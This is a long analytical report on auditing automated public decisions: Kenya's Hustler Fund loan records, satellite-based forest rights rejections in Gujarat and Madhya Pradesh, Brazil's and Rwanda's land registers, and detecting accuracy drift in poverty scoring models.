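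The second disclaimer, in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on the National Government Funds* (2025), concerns a fund that did not control its own lending. KCB, another bank and three phone companies handled the loans, repayments and records. The fund had no loan management system or credit policy. It had 119 approved posts but only 16 staff, who were seconded from a ministry department.

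By June 2024, KSh 8.74 billion, or 64% of borrowers' debt, had been outstanding for more than a year. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Financial Inclusion Fund (Hustler Fund)* (2026) gives KSh 13.2 billion, or 87%, for June 2025. This later figure is doubtful because it is exactly the corrected total that the fund was owed a year earlier. It seems to be based on the assumption that borrowers had paid off none of that debt, although they repaid KSh 16.4 billion during the year. The fund's own table is no more reliable. It lists 99% of the debt as one to two years old and none as less than a year old, but the debt had grown by about KSh 2 billion that year, so at least some of it had to be new.

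Both percentages are shares of the unpaid balance, which overstates defaults because bad loans stay in it while good ones drop out as people repay. By June 2025 the fund had lent a total of KSh 72.3 billion and recovered KSh 58.7 billion, leaving 19% unpaid. That figure understates defaults, because someone who borrows and repays the same KSh 500 ten times adds KSh 5,000 to the total lent. The Commission's report put the loss at KSh 340 of every KSh 500, or 68%. The government replied that this covered only the fund's first seven months, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Govt Defends Hustler Fund Against KHRC Report Alleging Failure*. That is a good reason not to use 68% as a current rate, but nobody has published a reliable default rate per borrower to replace it.

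### Borrowers not yet born

The auditors had no trustworthy register of borrowers to compare with the fund's data. They could still use plausibility checks, which require no earlier records, to look for entries that broke the fund's own rules or were impossible, such as a 2024 loan to someone with a birth date in 2050.

| Check | Audit year to June | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date in the future | 2024 | 42,981 people with loans, worth KSh 31.1 million |
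| Borrower under 18 | 2024 | 1,186 people with loans, the youngest customer 10 days old |
| Same loan listed more than once | 2024 | 880,013 loans, worth KSh 1.6 billion |
| Account closed before full repayment | 2025 | 386,735 accounts, with KSh 377 million still owing |
| New loan while an old one is unpaid | 2025 | 11,550 customers |
| Withdrawal larger than the customer's savings | 2025 | 37,042 customers |
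| No national identity number in the database | 2025 | 104,631 loans, worth KSh 116 million |

The first two rows total 44,167 people, whom Kenyans.co.ke's *Auditor General Exposes How Underage Kenyans Received Ksh31M Hustler Fund* describes as underage and unborn beneficiaries. The check proves only that the fund's data were wrong or that the fund broke its age limit. A future birth date must be an error, but a recorded age of 16 could be an error or a real loan to a minor.

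The future birth dates, which run from July 2024 to December 2073, may have come from software that misread two-digit years. Some software picks the matching year within 50 years of the present, so in 2024 it would turn "73" into 2073 but "74" into 1974. If that happened here, many of the borrowers with future birth dates were people over 50. Someone could test this by subtracting 100 years from each date and checking the results against the national identity register.

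Plausibility checks can also help locate a fault. Nearly all the Airtel and Telkom customers with future birth dates had received loans, compared with 13% of Safaricom's. The companies may have supplied different kinds of list, but an investigator would know to ask each company separately.

These checks cannot provide an error rate. The 44,167 were about one in 400 of the people the fund had served by then, but a borrower born in 1995 and recorded as born in 1985 would pass every check in the table, as would a fraudster who used a real adult's identity. The true number of faulty records could therefore be far higher.

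Wrong repayment records could damage the score more than wrong birth dates. If KCB's model treats a closed account as a repaid loan, it would learn from the 386,735 accounts as though many defaulters had repaid. A duplicate entry could make someone who had repaid look like a defaulter.

### The government's reply

The government blamed the problems in the first audit on data extraction errors, staff shortages and misnumbered notes, as Abdikadir reports in *Auditor General raises red flag over Hustler Fund management* (2024). That audit also found 114,213 borrowers who got a new loan before repaying the last. The fund called this "highly unlikely" given how its system was set up, according to The Star's *No money was lent irregularly* (2024). Yet two years later the auditors found 11,550 customers with overlapping loans.

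The fund gave a similar answer about the minors, saying the phone companies could not have lent to them because its terms forbid loans to anyone under 18. That does not explain why the records show such loans. The fund blamed the duplicates on another extraction error, which is more plausible because copying data between systems can easily repeat entries. But it could not prove this from its own records, because those also came from the companies. It said it planned to hire an outside auditor to examine the companies' systems, and set June 2026 as the date for resolving the findings.

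It could have started sooner with a random sample of 300 of the 44,167 borrowers. It has their phone numbers, so staff could call them, ask to see an identity card and find out whether they had taken the loan. If all 300 were adults, the rule of three would put the share of minors below about 1%.

Susan Mang'eni, the senior official responsible for the fund, has defended lending to people who may not repay. She argued that the state cannot blacklist citizens and still expect them to take part in the economy, and that it does not punish pupils who fail after it has paid for their schooling. This is a reasonable case for accepting losses, and it also makes accurate records more important, because the fund still blocks people it believes have defaulted.

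### From the fund to the bank

Errors in the fund's records can also affect lending elsewhere. KCB says access to the fund's data helped it increase its mobile lending by 30% in 2025, to KSh 544 billion. That is about 30 times what the fund lent in the year to June 2025. According to Kenyans.co.ke's *Why World Bank Wants Hustler Fund Borrowers' Data*, former trade minister Moses Kuria said the World Bank wanted other banks to have the data too, because it considered the fund's credit score the best in Kenya.

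KCB's growth shows that the data are commercially useful, but not that they are accurate about each borrower. Suppose a woman repaid her KSh 500, but a duplicate entry shows the loan as unpaid. If KCB refuses her because of that entry, she has no chance to show that it was wrong. KCB could test the data by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse because of the fund's records. If most repaid, it would have evidence that either the records or the weight it gives them needed correcting.

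### Is it fair to lend to people who may default?

In the example of the 200 random loans, 60 people default on loans they would otherwise not have received. They may lose access to credit or sell belongings to pay part of the debt. The lender approved them partly for its own benefit, despite predicting that they were bad risks. This is a serious objection to approving loans at random when annual rates are 195% to 287%, as in Nigeria.

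But the lender wrongly refused 2,800 people, and it will go on refusing them unless it tests its score. The Nigerian trial also gives some evidence that random approval does not harm borrowers on average, at least within three months. An average can hide harm to those who default, so this evidence supports small trials with safeguards better than lending freely to everyone with a low score.

A lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, charging no late fees and leaving out anyone who already has heavy debts. Each safeguard weakens the estimate somewhat. If the lender leaves out people in debt, it learns nothing about them. If it announces that defaulters will face no consequences, more people will default than under normal terms. To avoid this, it can apply its usual terms until it has recorded the outcome, then cancel the debt and restore the defaulter's access to credit.

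Repayment is also an incomplete measure of whether a loan was a good idea, since a family may repay by eating less. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* describes work on a second score to predict whether a loan is likely to benefit the applicant. A lender could use this score to choose whom to leave out of a trial, but it would have to be trained on welfare data that include defaulters.

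Random approval is easier to justify for benefits than for loans, because families do not have to repay them. But it is often unnecessary. When eligibility depends on a fact that already exists, such as a household's consumption or property, the agency can visit a random sample of the families it refused. Giving Bismillah Bee grain for six months would not have revealed whether her family owned a car, but checking the registration number did. It may still be right to give the sampled families benefits during the check so that they do not go hungry.

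An agency learns something new by approving people when its decision depends on how they would respond to help. Poland's job centres denied most programmes to people in profile III, so nobody could observe how they would have done with more support. The centres could have offered places to a random sample of this group and compared the share who found work with the share among the rest, since some would have found jobs anyway. If places were limited, someone else would have had to wait, so the fairest trial would have added places.

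An agency must not later reclaim the money from people it approved at random, because a family told to repay it would be in the same position as a borrower who defaults.

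## Checking land decisions where titles were never recorded

To check its decisions, a land office has to find out who was entitled to the land, often where nobody ever issued a title. It can't test its refusals as a lender can, by approving a random sample of the people it turned down, because a field it gives to one family may already belong to another.

Unlike a household's consumption, a land boundary may not exist before someone tries to measure it. Two families may have farmed up to the same row of bushes for decades without deciding which side of it the boundary is on. If they agree on the middle when a surveyor comes, their agreement creates part of the ground truth that the register records. The record's quality depends on whether the right people were there and felt free to speak.

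### Three questions about one field

A land decision can be right about the position of a plot and wrong about everything else.

| Question | What a satellite image can show | Who else may know |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the plot lie? | Hedges, paths and changes of crop | The neighbours on each side |
| Who uses it? | That somebody cultivated it | The village |
| Who holds the right to it? | Nothing | Relatives, elders, a court |

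India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 raises all three questions. It lets families claim up to four hectares of state forest that they occupied before 13 December 2005 and still occupied when the Act took effect. An old image may show that someone was farming the plot in 2005, but not whether that person was the claimant, a tenant or a cousin who has since died.

### From an image to a refusal

An automated check starts with a satellite or drone image. Software first aligns the image with map coordinates, and an error in alignment shifts every plot in the village. It then detects the edges of fields, or classifies each patch of ground as crops, forest or something else. Next, it compares the claimed plot with the result and with maps of other claims and protected land, and calculates the overlaps. Finally, it applies a rule to those overlaps to reach a decision, for example to refuse any claim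 where less than half of the plot looks cultivated.

A satellite classification of farmland may not match the legal definition. Down To Earth's *Can technology support forest rights process* reports that critics of a satellite study in Maharashtra objected to its assumption that farmland has no trees. India's forest rules count tree crops and fields left fallow in rotation as part of a family's cultivated land. A field that was fallow in rotation in 2005 therefore meets the legal test, although it may look like scrub from above.

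The overlap rule can also treat people unequally. Suppose the software flags any property with an overlap of more than 5% of its area, and the owners of a 10-hectare farm and the 1,000-hectare ranch next door have drawn maps that overlap by one hectare. The software flags the farm (10%) but not the ranch (0.1%), even if the rancher drew the line in the wrong place.

### What a boundary score measures

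Developers usually score a boundary by its intersection over union, the area the drawn and true plots share divided by the total area they cover together. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose a field measures 100 metres from east to west and 80 metres from north to south, and the software draws it with the right shape but 10 metres too far east. The real and drawn rectangles share 90 × 80 = 7,200 square metres. Together they cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 7,200 = 8,800 square metres, so the score is 7,200/8,800, or 0.82. The table applies the same 10-metre shift to other fields.

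| Field | Shared area (m²) | Combined area (m²) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 24 m | 480 | 960 | 0.50 |
| 100 × 80 m | 7,200 | 8,800 | 0.82 |
| 400 × 320 m | 124,800 | 131,200 | 0.95 |

A developer who tests the software mainly on large farms will report a high average score that is weak evidence of how well it works for smallholders. Even at a score of 0.82, the error may be serious, because the middle family has lost a strip of 800 square metres that could contain its only well.

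The score also depends on who drew the "true" plot. If an assistant traced it from the same image the software used, both will follow the visible hedge, even if two brothers have divided the field along a line that no image would show. A boundary can also score a perfect 1 when the plot is registered to the wrong person, such as when a widow farms the field and her brother-in-law registers it as his.

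### Gujarat's satellite maps

In the Indian state of Gujarat, villages began receiving forest claims in 2008. A village committee inspects each plot, and the village assembly, or gram sabha, passes a resolution on the claim. Two higher committees of officials and local councillors then examine it, and the district committee makes the final decision.

The petitioners in *Action Research in Community Health & Development v State of Gujarat* (2013), a Gujarat High Court case, said that people filed about 182,000 individual land claims and that higher committees rejected 113,000 that village assemblies had approved. Where the forest department had no records, the state told the committees to use maps from BISAG, a state mapping institute. BISAG laid each village map over images from 2005 and 2007 and marked the areas that looked cultivated as common blocks, without separating each family's fields.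 Committee members then had to work out where a claimant's plot lay. The petitioners said that the members usually guessed, and that in almost every village the maps left out 40% to 50% of the cultivated land people had claimed.

The petitioners' own breakdown does not support the claim that all 113,000 rejections were based solely on satellite images. Campaigners still make this claim, for example in *Millions of Tribals and Forest Dwellers Risk Eviction Orders After April 2nd* (2025).

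| Reason for rejection, according to the petitioners | Claims |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence, and no support from the BISAG map | 45,000 |
| Too little evidence, with no image consulted | 29,000 |
| No certificate of tribal status | 9,000 |
| No proof of being a traditional forest dweller | 8,500 |
| Claimant not in possession of the land | 7,000 |
| Not explained | 14,500 |

The maps counted against about 40% of the rejected claimants. In another 26% of cases, the committees never looked at an image, though one might have helped a family that had no papers.

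The state had a serious argument for using satellite images. An inspection in 2008 shows what a field looked like that year, but the legal question is about 2005, and satellite images are among the few records made at the time. The petitioners did not object to the images themselves, but wanted someone to walk each plot with a GPS device, record its corners and mark them on the image. Some claimants had done this with images bought from the agency that supplied BISAG, but the committees would not consider the results.

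By the time the court ruled in May 2013, an amendment to the national rules allowed satellite images to supplement other evidence but not replace it. The judges wrote that they did not want officials to treat claims "in a slipshod manner", but that deciding a claim on images alone would defeat the purpose of the Act. They did not grant the petitioners' request to declare BISAG's method unscientific, but they ordered the committees to decide 128,866 pending claims on wider evidence, including photographs from field inspections, old receipts and images from sources other than BISAG, and to give reasons for every refusal.

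### Thirty refusals in Khedasan

In January 2024, a district committee sent 30 people in the village of Khedasan notices rejecting their forest rights claims. Vats (2024) reports in *Why Gujarat’s use of tech to verify forest rights claims is concerning* that the notices cited a satellite check by the GEER Foundation, a research body set up by the state forest department. An official told Vats that the villagers had also failed to provide other evidence, but the villagers said they had submitted a GPS survey and their assembly's approval. In reply to an information request, the committee confirmed that it had relied on the GEER report.

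GEER had not shared its maps, so nobody in Khedasan could check whether it had looked at the right fields. An official later said GEER had agreed to share them. If it does, a reviewer could plot the GPS coordinates of the villagers' field corners on GEER's images and find out whether the two sides disagree about where the fields are or about what the images show.

In the neighbouring district of Aravalli, where GEER also checked claims, the committee refused 207 of 478. Claimants received a list of three possible reasons without learning which one applied to them. Earlier, Counterview's *Gujarat govt admits slow progress in land allocation to tribal farmers* (2017) had found 142 identically worded refusal letters in the state.

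Official statistics do not show these refusals. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs' *Claims under FRA, 2006* (2026), a table given to parliament, lists no rejected individual claims in Gujarat at the end of 2025 and 84,387 claims pending. The state probably counts refused claims as pending because the court told it to reconsider them. Some claimants have never had a decision. In Gujarat High Court's *Khant Kaliyabhai Chhaganbhai v State of Gujarat* (2026), farmers from the village of Rampura said they had applied in October 2008 with their assembly's support. In March 2026, the court ordered the state to hear them and decide as soon as possible.

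### How far to trust the village

The campaigners' 2025 briefing says that village assemblies in Gujarat approved 98% of claims, while the next committee accepted only 62%. The gap does not show which body was wrong. Neighbours are good witnesses to the line between their fields, because moving it would take land from one of them. They have less reason to contradict each other about claims to state-owned forest, since no villager loses when the assembly approves one.

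The rules partly address this by involving forest officials, who have a reason to object. The officials must attend the inspection and sign the record. If they miss it and object later, the village must inspect the plot again. If they also miss the second inspection, the assembly's inspection findings are final. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to an approval when a forest official attended and could not dispute the evidence than when nobody with an opposing interest came.

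### VanMitra in Madhya Pradesh

By 2019, the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh had rejected 354,787 of 579,411 individual forest claims, or 61%. That February, the Supreme Court ordered states to evict people whose claims had failed, then suspended the order two weeks later and asked the states how they had reached their decisions. According to SabrangIndia's *MP gov’t acknowledges historical injustice on tribal communities in rejecting land claims*, a committee in Madhya Pradesh examined a sample of rejected cases and found that officials had never formally told the claimants about the rejections.

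The state decided to review the rejections through VanMitra, an online portal and phone app that it launched in October 2019. VanMitra passes files from the village to the two higher committees. People make the decision at every stage, so the review formally has complete human oversight.

As of October 2022, district committees had reviewed 151,929 claims and rejected 116,758 of them, or 77%, according to Down To Earth's *IFR review*. Down To Earth concludes that the rejection rate rose by almost 16 points, from 61%, but the two rates aren't comparable because the 61% was a share of all claims, while the 77% was mostly a share of claims that had already been rejected once. Approving any of those lowers the overall rate. If all the reviewed claims were earlier rejections, the review reversed 35,171 of them and brought the state's overall rejection rate down to about 55%. This estimate is rough,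 because some people also used the portal to file new or pending claims, but it is consistent with the ministry's figures for the end of 2025, when 53% of individual claims stood rejected.

The state thus admitted error in nearly a quarter of the cases it reviewed. The other three-quarters are good evidence that the original refusals were right only if the review was independent, and there is reason to doubt that it was. Antaram Awase, the secretary of one village's forest committee, told Down To Earth that local officials and forest guards held the passwords to the committee's account, rejected claims behind closed doors, and uploaded fake resolutions and old photographs. In IndiaSpend's *How MP Govt’s VanMitra Portal Threatens Tribal Rights Over Forest Land*, residents of the village of Oria Mal said their assembly had supported the claims, while the portal recorded a rejection at village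 level.

The statistics make these accounts more plausible. Researchers quoted by IndiaSpend found that 72% of claims on VanMitra had failed at the village stage by June 2021, while villages in Gujarat approved 98%. It would be odd for villagers to reject nearly three-quarters of their neighbours' claims, although the states differ and claims that have failed once may be weaker than new ones. A reviewer could test this without satellite images by reading out the portal's decisions at village assemblies, in a random sample of villages, and asking whether the assemblies had made those decisions.

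Claimants could not easily notice a false entry. None of the 25 whom IndiaSpend contacted had filed their claim personally. Most relied on paid operators, and the website was often down. But Sonia Meena, the state's director of tribal affairs, said that such outages were uncommon and that the one in autumn 2023 was for temporary maintenance.

The published totals are still hard to reconcile, although the portal was supposed to produce a clear record. Nitnaware's *20 years since Forest Rights Act* reports that, according to campaigners in November 2026, nearly half of the claims reviewed on VanMitra failed again, well below the earlier 77%. The same campaigners cite official figures of 260,707 individual titles in June 2026, about 6,000 fewer than the ministry had reported six months before. In another answer to parliament, the Ministry of Tribal Affairs listed −94,464 rejections for 2021.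 A negative number can arise when states move old rejections back to "pending" and the ministry subtracts one year's total from the next. Something similar may have happened in the first half of 2026, when national rejections fell by about 77,000 and pending claims rose by about 288,000, judging by the June totals in Kashmir Life's *Only 6,020 Titles Distributed Against 46,090 FRA Claims in Jammu Kashmir*. A fall in rejections therefore does not mean that more families got land.

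The Tribal Affairs Ministry cannot settle the matter from its own evidence. A minister told parliament that the ministry had not carried out any field verification, according to Lokmat Times. In October 2026 the ministry named reviewing rejected claims and reconciling its data as priorities, according to IANS's *Tribal Affairs Ministry says 25 lakh titles distributed under Forest Rights Act* (2026).

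### Two villages that drew their own maps

Elsewhere in Madhya Pradesh, villagers used similar technology to correct the state's mistakes. ATREE's *Securing IFR for the forest villages of Madhya Pradesh using geospatial technology* describes how the research organisation trained teams in Pondi and Sheetalpani to map every plot with a phone app. Earlier titles had left out some fields, understated the size of others and included maps that owners could not use to find their land. ATREE says the state had recognised only 20% to 50% of the land in forest villages generally.

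The teams mapped the whole village, including ponds, grazing land and the school, so that omitted fields would appear as gaps and fields claimed by two families would appear as overlaps. The assemblies then checked and corrected the maps and settled the conflicts. The head of the district administration accepted that the earlier titles were wrong, and the district committee approved the new maps and began issuing titles. ATREE is describing its own project, and two villages with expert help are a small test. But the method established who held each field, which BISAG's common blocks had left unresolved.

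### Brazil's self-declared boundaries

Brazil's rural environmental register, the CAR, starts with a map that every rural landholder has to draw, showing the property's boundaries, forest, rivers and farmland. The register is meant to help the state check whether landholders keep as much native vegetation as the law requires, but registration does not prove ownership.

The register covers 436.9 million hectares but lacks another 24.6 million that should be in it, according to O Presente Rural's *Código Florestal avança no CAR, mas estagna na recuperação ambiental das propriedades* (2026). State agencies still receive new registrations faster than they can analyse them, which raises the risk of improper overlaps and land conflicts.

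Software can flag an overlap once two people have mapped the same ground. A rule in the Diário Oficial do Estado do Pará (2026), the official gazette of an Amazonian state, allows officials to suspend a registration that overlaps with certain protected areas, or with a registration they have already validated, by more than a set tolerance. They can also suspend it if the owner gives no adequate explanation. This protects whoever is validated first. If officials validate a map that includes part of a neighbour's farm, the neighbour's registration will then overlap with a validated one and may be suspended. A family that has never registered produces no overlap, so the absence of a flag does not show that nobody else uses the land.

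Analysts also check what owners declare about land use. ICV's *Análise comparativa do mapeamento declarado no CAR no estado de Mato Grosso* (2025) compares owners' maps with a reference map of land cover. It describes the official analysis as complex, costly and slow, and automated comparison as a promising way to speed it up. Such a comparison can reveal that an owner has marked pasture as forest, but a land-cover map does not show who holds the land.

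Staffing limits how much people can correct. ICV (2023) found that two analysts were responsible for validating all registrations in the state of Acre. Câmara dos Deputados' *Cadastro Ambiental Rural*, a set of slides for a hearing in the lower house of Brazil's congress, put progress at 90% in São Paulo and 72% in Pará, while Roraima had started on only 13 registrations, or 0.05%.

The high percentages can mislead, because an analysis that officials have started may be far from finished. Climate Policy Initiative's *Onde Estamos na Implementação do Código Florestal* (2024) counts started and completed analyses separately. The Serviço Florestal Brasileiro, the federal forest service, treats an analysis as complete only when it has produced a final diagnosis of whether the property complies with environmental law. The difference can be large. Gomes, Nunes and colleagues (2026) found that 99%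 of the registrations analysed by December 2021 in ten municipalities in south-east Pará still had unresolved problems, and only 107 could go on to the next stage.

### When the drawn line decides a loan

Brazil has begun to use these boundaries in decisions about farm credit. A rule requires lenders to consult a government list that links each registered property to deforestation seen by satellite. It set starting dates of 1 April 2026 for larger properties and 4 January 2027 for smaller ones. The environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente) says it simply overlays the outlines of cleared land on the boundaries in the register and records whether each property is eligible for credit.

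Suppose a farmer registers his property with a one-kilometre edge drawn 20 metres too far out, so that it includes two hectares of his neighbour's land. If the neighbour clears that land, the software finds deforestation on the farmer's property, and a bank may refuse him a loan. The satellite detected real clearing, but the boundary error led the software to attribute it to the wrong person. The Ministério do Meio Ambiente warns that an overlap alone creates no presumption of illegality.

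The farmer could ask to correct his boundary. But a farmer who had cleared the forest could also redraw his boundary to leave the clearing out, and an analyst who looks only at the new map cannot tell the two cases apart. The analyst should ask for the neighbour's agreement before accepting the change, because the neighbour can tell them apart and has a reason to object to taking on two hectares of illegal clearing.

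### Rwanda's walked boundaries

Rwanda sought this agreement at the start. It registered almost every plot in the country between a pilot in 2008–09 and the early 2010s. Neighbours walked the boundaries together while trained local people (parasurveyors) marked the lines on printed aerial photographs or satellite images. According to *Delivering Large-Scale Land Certification Programmes*, an account by the consultancy DAI, a local land committee then recorded who claimed each plot, how the claimants were related and how they used the land. The committee listed disputes separately and referred them to others to resolve. The state issued titles after a public period for objections and corrections.

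*Sustaining the success of the systematic land tenure registration in Rwanda* reports that the land authority marked out 11.4 million of an estimated 11.5 million plots in less than three years, for under $6 each. The procedure was cheap because it used ordinary photographs and local labour. It also handled three questions separately, using photographs to locate each plot, neighbours to confirm who used it, and a committee to record who claimed the right to it.

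An objection period helps only people who know about it and dare to object. An owner working in another town may miss it, and a woman who is not legally married may not want to challenge her partner's family. The number of disputes on the committee's list is therefore a poor measure of how many people disagreed. A 2011 World Bank survey put the likelihood of a household facing a land dispute at 20% on average, 26% for the poorest quarter and 16% for the richest. These figures are expectations rather than counts of disputes, but they suggest looking among the poorest households for people who kept quiet.

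A land office could measure how well the public display catches errors by leaving known errors in the list. If staff find 100 copying errors before the display, they can count how many the owners report and correct the rest afterwards. If owners report 60, the display catches about 60% of errors of that kind. It would probably catch a smaller share of the entries that leave out a wife or a tenant, because the person who comes to read the list may benefit from the omission.

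Even a correct register goes out of date when people sell, divide or inherit land without registering the change. Ali, in *Using Administrative Data to Assess the Impact and Sustainability*, found that registered sales in 2014/15 came to 5.6% a year for residential land in the capital, Kigali, but only 0.1% for farmland in the rest of the country. Farmers may sell less often than city residents, but the fees also gave them a reason to keep transfers informal. The blog Hakipensheni (2019) reports that each transaction cost 30,000 francs regardless of plot size, and quotes a minister as saying that families tended not to register inheritances and gifts. In the 2011 survey, people willing to pay for a first certificate would pay at most 1,134 francs on average, less than 4% of that fee.

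SDG16+'s *How land titling prevented conflict* reports that recorded transactions rose tenfold between 2012 and 2017. The rate could still be low, because a tenfold rise from one plot in 10,000 would reach only one in 1,000. Suppose 2% of farm plots change hands each year by any means, and owners register one in twenty of those transfers. After ten years, about one entry in six would name the wrong holder. New aerial photographs would not reveal these errors, because the boundaries could all still be correct. The land office would have to visit a random sample of plots and ask the people farming them, and their neighbours, whose land it is now.

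## Detecting drift when outcomes are not recorded

A poverty score becomes less accurate as households and the economy change. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, so it can compare its predictions with the results. An agency that predicts household consumption can't do this unless it measures some households' consumption again. Many monitoring methods avoid that expense by checking only the data that go into the score.

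### Two kinds of drift in one household

The invented rural family from the Kenyan example has four members, a radio and a covered toilet. The formula predicts that they consume KSh 4,770 per person, so their premium is KSh 525 a month. If the eldest daughter married and moved out, the formula would predict KSh 5,380 for each of the other three, and the premium would be KSh 444. If families of three with a radio and a covered toilet do consume about KSh 5,380 per person, the formula still works, and the agency only has to find out that the daughter has left. Input drift occurs when many households change in this way.

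Now suppose nobody moves out, but a drought halves the family's consumption to about KSh 2,385 per person. The family should pay only the minimum of KSh 300. It still has the radio and the toilet, so the formula still predicts KSh 4,770 and the agency still charges KSh 525. This is relationship drift, because the same possessions now go with a much lower standard of living.

### The population stability index

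Banks commonly check for input drift with the population stability index. It compares the share of people in each group when the designers built the score with the share now:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

Suppose 50% of households had electricity in the original survey and 60% have it now. The index is

(0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60/0.50) + (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

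Both terms are positive, since a falling share gives two negative numbers whose product is positive. Changes in different groups therefore cannot cancel out.

Financial firms typically treat an index above 0.2 as a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). The share of households with electricity would have to rise from 50% to about 72% to exceed that threshold. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. Significance tests, by contrast, pick up trivial changes in large samples. With a million households, even a rise from 50% to 50.1% would be statistically significant.

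A high index can also be a false alarm. If families learn that a radio raises their premium and stop declaring it, the index will rise even though they own as many radios as before. Someone has to investigate why the answers changed.

A low index is more dangerous than a high one, because nobody will investigate it. If a drought halves consumption while roofs and radios stay the same, the share of households in each group does not change. The index is then zero, even though every prediction is twice as high as it should be. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly warn that debt collection scores can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for people to pay.

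The index will also be zero if the agency never asks families the questions again, because the old answers will be compared with themselves. New answers would solve that problem but would not reveal the drought.

A drought that halved every household's consumption would not change the ranking of households, so it would matter less to a programme that only selects the poorest than to Kenya's insurer. A real drought would also change the ranking, because it hurts farmers more than teachers.

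### Why inputs alone cannot reveal accuracy

A better index could not detect the drought from the same data. The agency has identical answers in the normal year and the drought year, so any calculation that uses only those answers gives the same result for both, even though the scores are reasonably accurate in the normal year and far too high in the drought year.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the old inputs and outcomes, and everything about the new inputs. The analyst still cannot calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases without assumptions that determine exactly how the new outcomes depend on the inputs. Two common assumptions are that

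- people with the same inputs are as likely to have a given outcome as before (covariate shift), or
- people with the same outcome are as likely to have given inputs as before (label shift).

These sound similar but can lead to very different conclusions. In this invented example, a programme accepts every household without a radio, and the number of such households rises from 450 to 600 in every 1,000.

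| | Old survey | Now, if households without a radio are as likely to be poor as before (and likewise those with one) | Now, if poor households are as likely to lack a radio as before (and likewise the others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio | 450 | 600 | 600 |
| Poor | 400 | 473 | 700 |
| Poor but refused | 100 | 73 | 175 |
| Not poor but accepted | 150 | 200 | 75 |
| Exclusion error rate | 25% | 15% | 25% |

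The first assumption might be reasonable if the programme had expanded into areas where fewer people own radios. The second might be reasonable if a recession had made more families poor and led them to sell their radios. The agency sees 600 households without a radio in both cases, so it cannot tell whether 473 or 700 are poor. To find out, it has to measure consumption in some of them.

### Estimates based on a model's confidence

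Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the probabilities a model produces. If a model gives each of 1,000 families an 80% chance of being above the poverty line, and the agency classifies them all as not poor, the tool estimates that 800 of the classifications are right. This works only if the model is well calibrated. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines calibration as a match between a model's confidence and its actual chance of being correct.

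A drought can break that match. The families' answers stay the same, so the model still gives each an 80% chance, even if only 500 of them are now above the line. The tool then still estimates 80% accuracy when the real accuracy is 50%. Solozobov notes that such estimates are typically too high when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

Garg and colleagues developed a different way to estimate a model's accuracy. They take old cases with known outcomes and choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is their estimate of its accuracy on the new cases. In tests on image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. This is evidence that the method works for the kinds of shift in those datasets, but the researchers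 acknowledge that it must fail for others.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method for monitoring performance under gradual change, which its developers tested on yearbook portraits from several decades, among other data. The method can also request true labels for some cases. Someone can easily label an old photograph, but finding out a household's consumption requires an interview.

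Solozobov added artificial drift to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud detection dataset and tested whether monitoring without outcomes could detect it. The monitor detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the relationship between the inputs and fraud changed. The test used one dataset and simulated drift, but the failure follows from the mathematics, so there is no reason to expect a different result with household data.

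### How quickly poverty scores go out of date

In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock used national surveys from six low- and middle-income countries to measure how quickly proxy means tests lose accuracy. They found that accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year, while programmes typically update their formulas only every five to eight years.

The 2023 version of *Moving targets* covers four African countries over ten years. Inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4% with up-to-date data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year the data went without an update. At that rate, they would reach about 51% after five years and 56% after eight.

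Old household data added about three times as much error as old weights. Of the 1.7-point increase each year, roughly 1.3 points came from families whose circumstances had changed since they answered the questions, and 0.4 from weights that no longer fitted. After five years, an agency that calculated new weights but kept the old answers would remove only about 2 of the 8.5 points of added error. Asking families the questions again would remove much more, even with the old weights.

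Kenya's formula uses a 2021 survey, and families have been registering their answers since October 2024. If Kenya followed the African averages, the formula's age would have added about 2 points of error by late 2026, and the answers' age up to 2.6 points. These estimates are rough because the averages describe gradual change in other places and times, and a drought or recession could add more error in a few months.

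Aiken and colleagues recommend that most programmes update both the household data and the formula every one to three years. That advice depends on their assumptions about what surveys cost and how much harm an agency does by giving benefits to the wrong people. A programme that distributes little money might reasonably wait longer.

### A retrained model in Haiti

Phone records are always up to date, so a phone-based score avoids the problem of old answers. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) tested whether such a score stays accurate. The study used a 2018 household survey in Haiti and phoned participants again in April 2021. For 505 people, it had both surveys and phone records from around each date. It measured wealth with an index of 14 possessions, such as a fridge or a motorbike.

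| Model | Wealth it predicts | Correlation with measured wealth | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first survey | 2018 | 0.438 | 0.192 |
| Trained on the first survey | 2021 | 0.366 | 0.130 |
| Trained on the second survey | 2021 | 0.318 | 0.101 |

According to the abstract, the old model performed 15% to 30% worse than the newly trained one, but in the table the old model did better. The 15% to 30% figure seems to describe the old model's own decline between 2018 and 2021, which was 16% by correlation and 32% by R-squared.

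This result is not a good reason for agencies to keep their old models. The researchers tested the old model on the same 505 people they had trained it on, but tested the new model on people they had left out of its training. People who were wealthy in 2018 were often still wealthy in 2021, so the old model could benefit from having already fitted those individuals. With 505 people, each correlation also has a margin of error of 0.07 to 0.08, so the gap between 0.366 and 0.318 could easily be chance.

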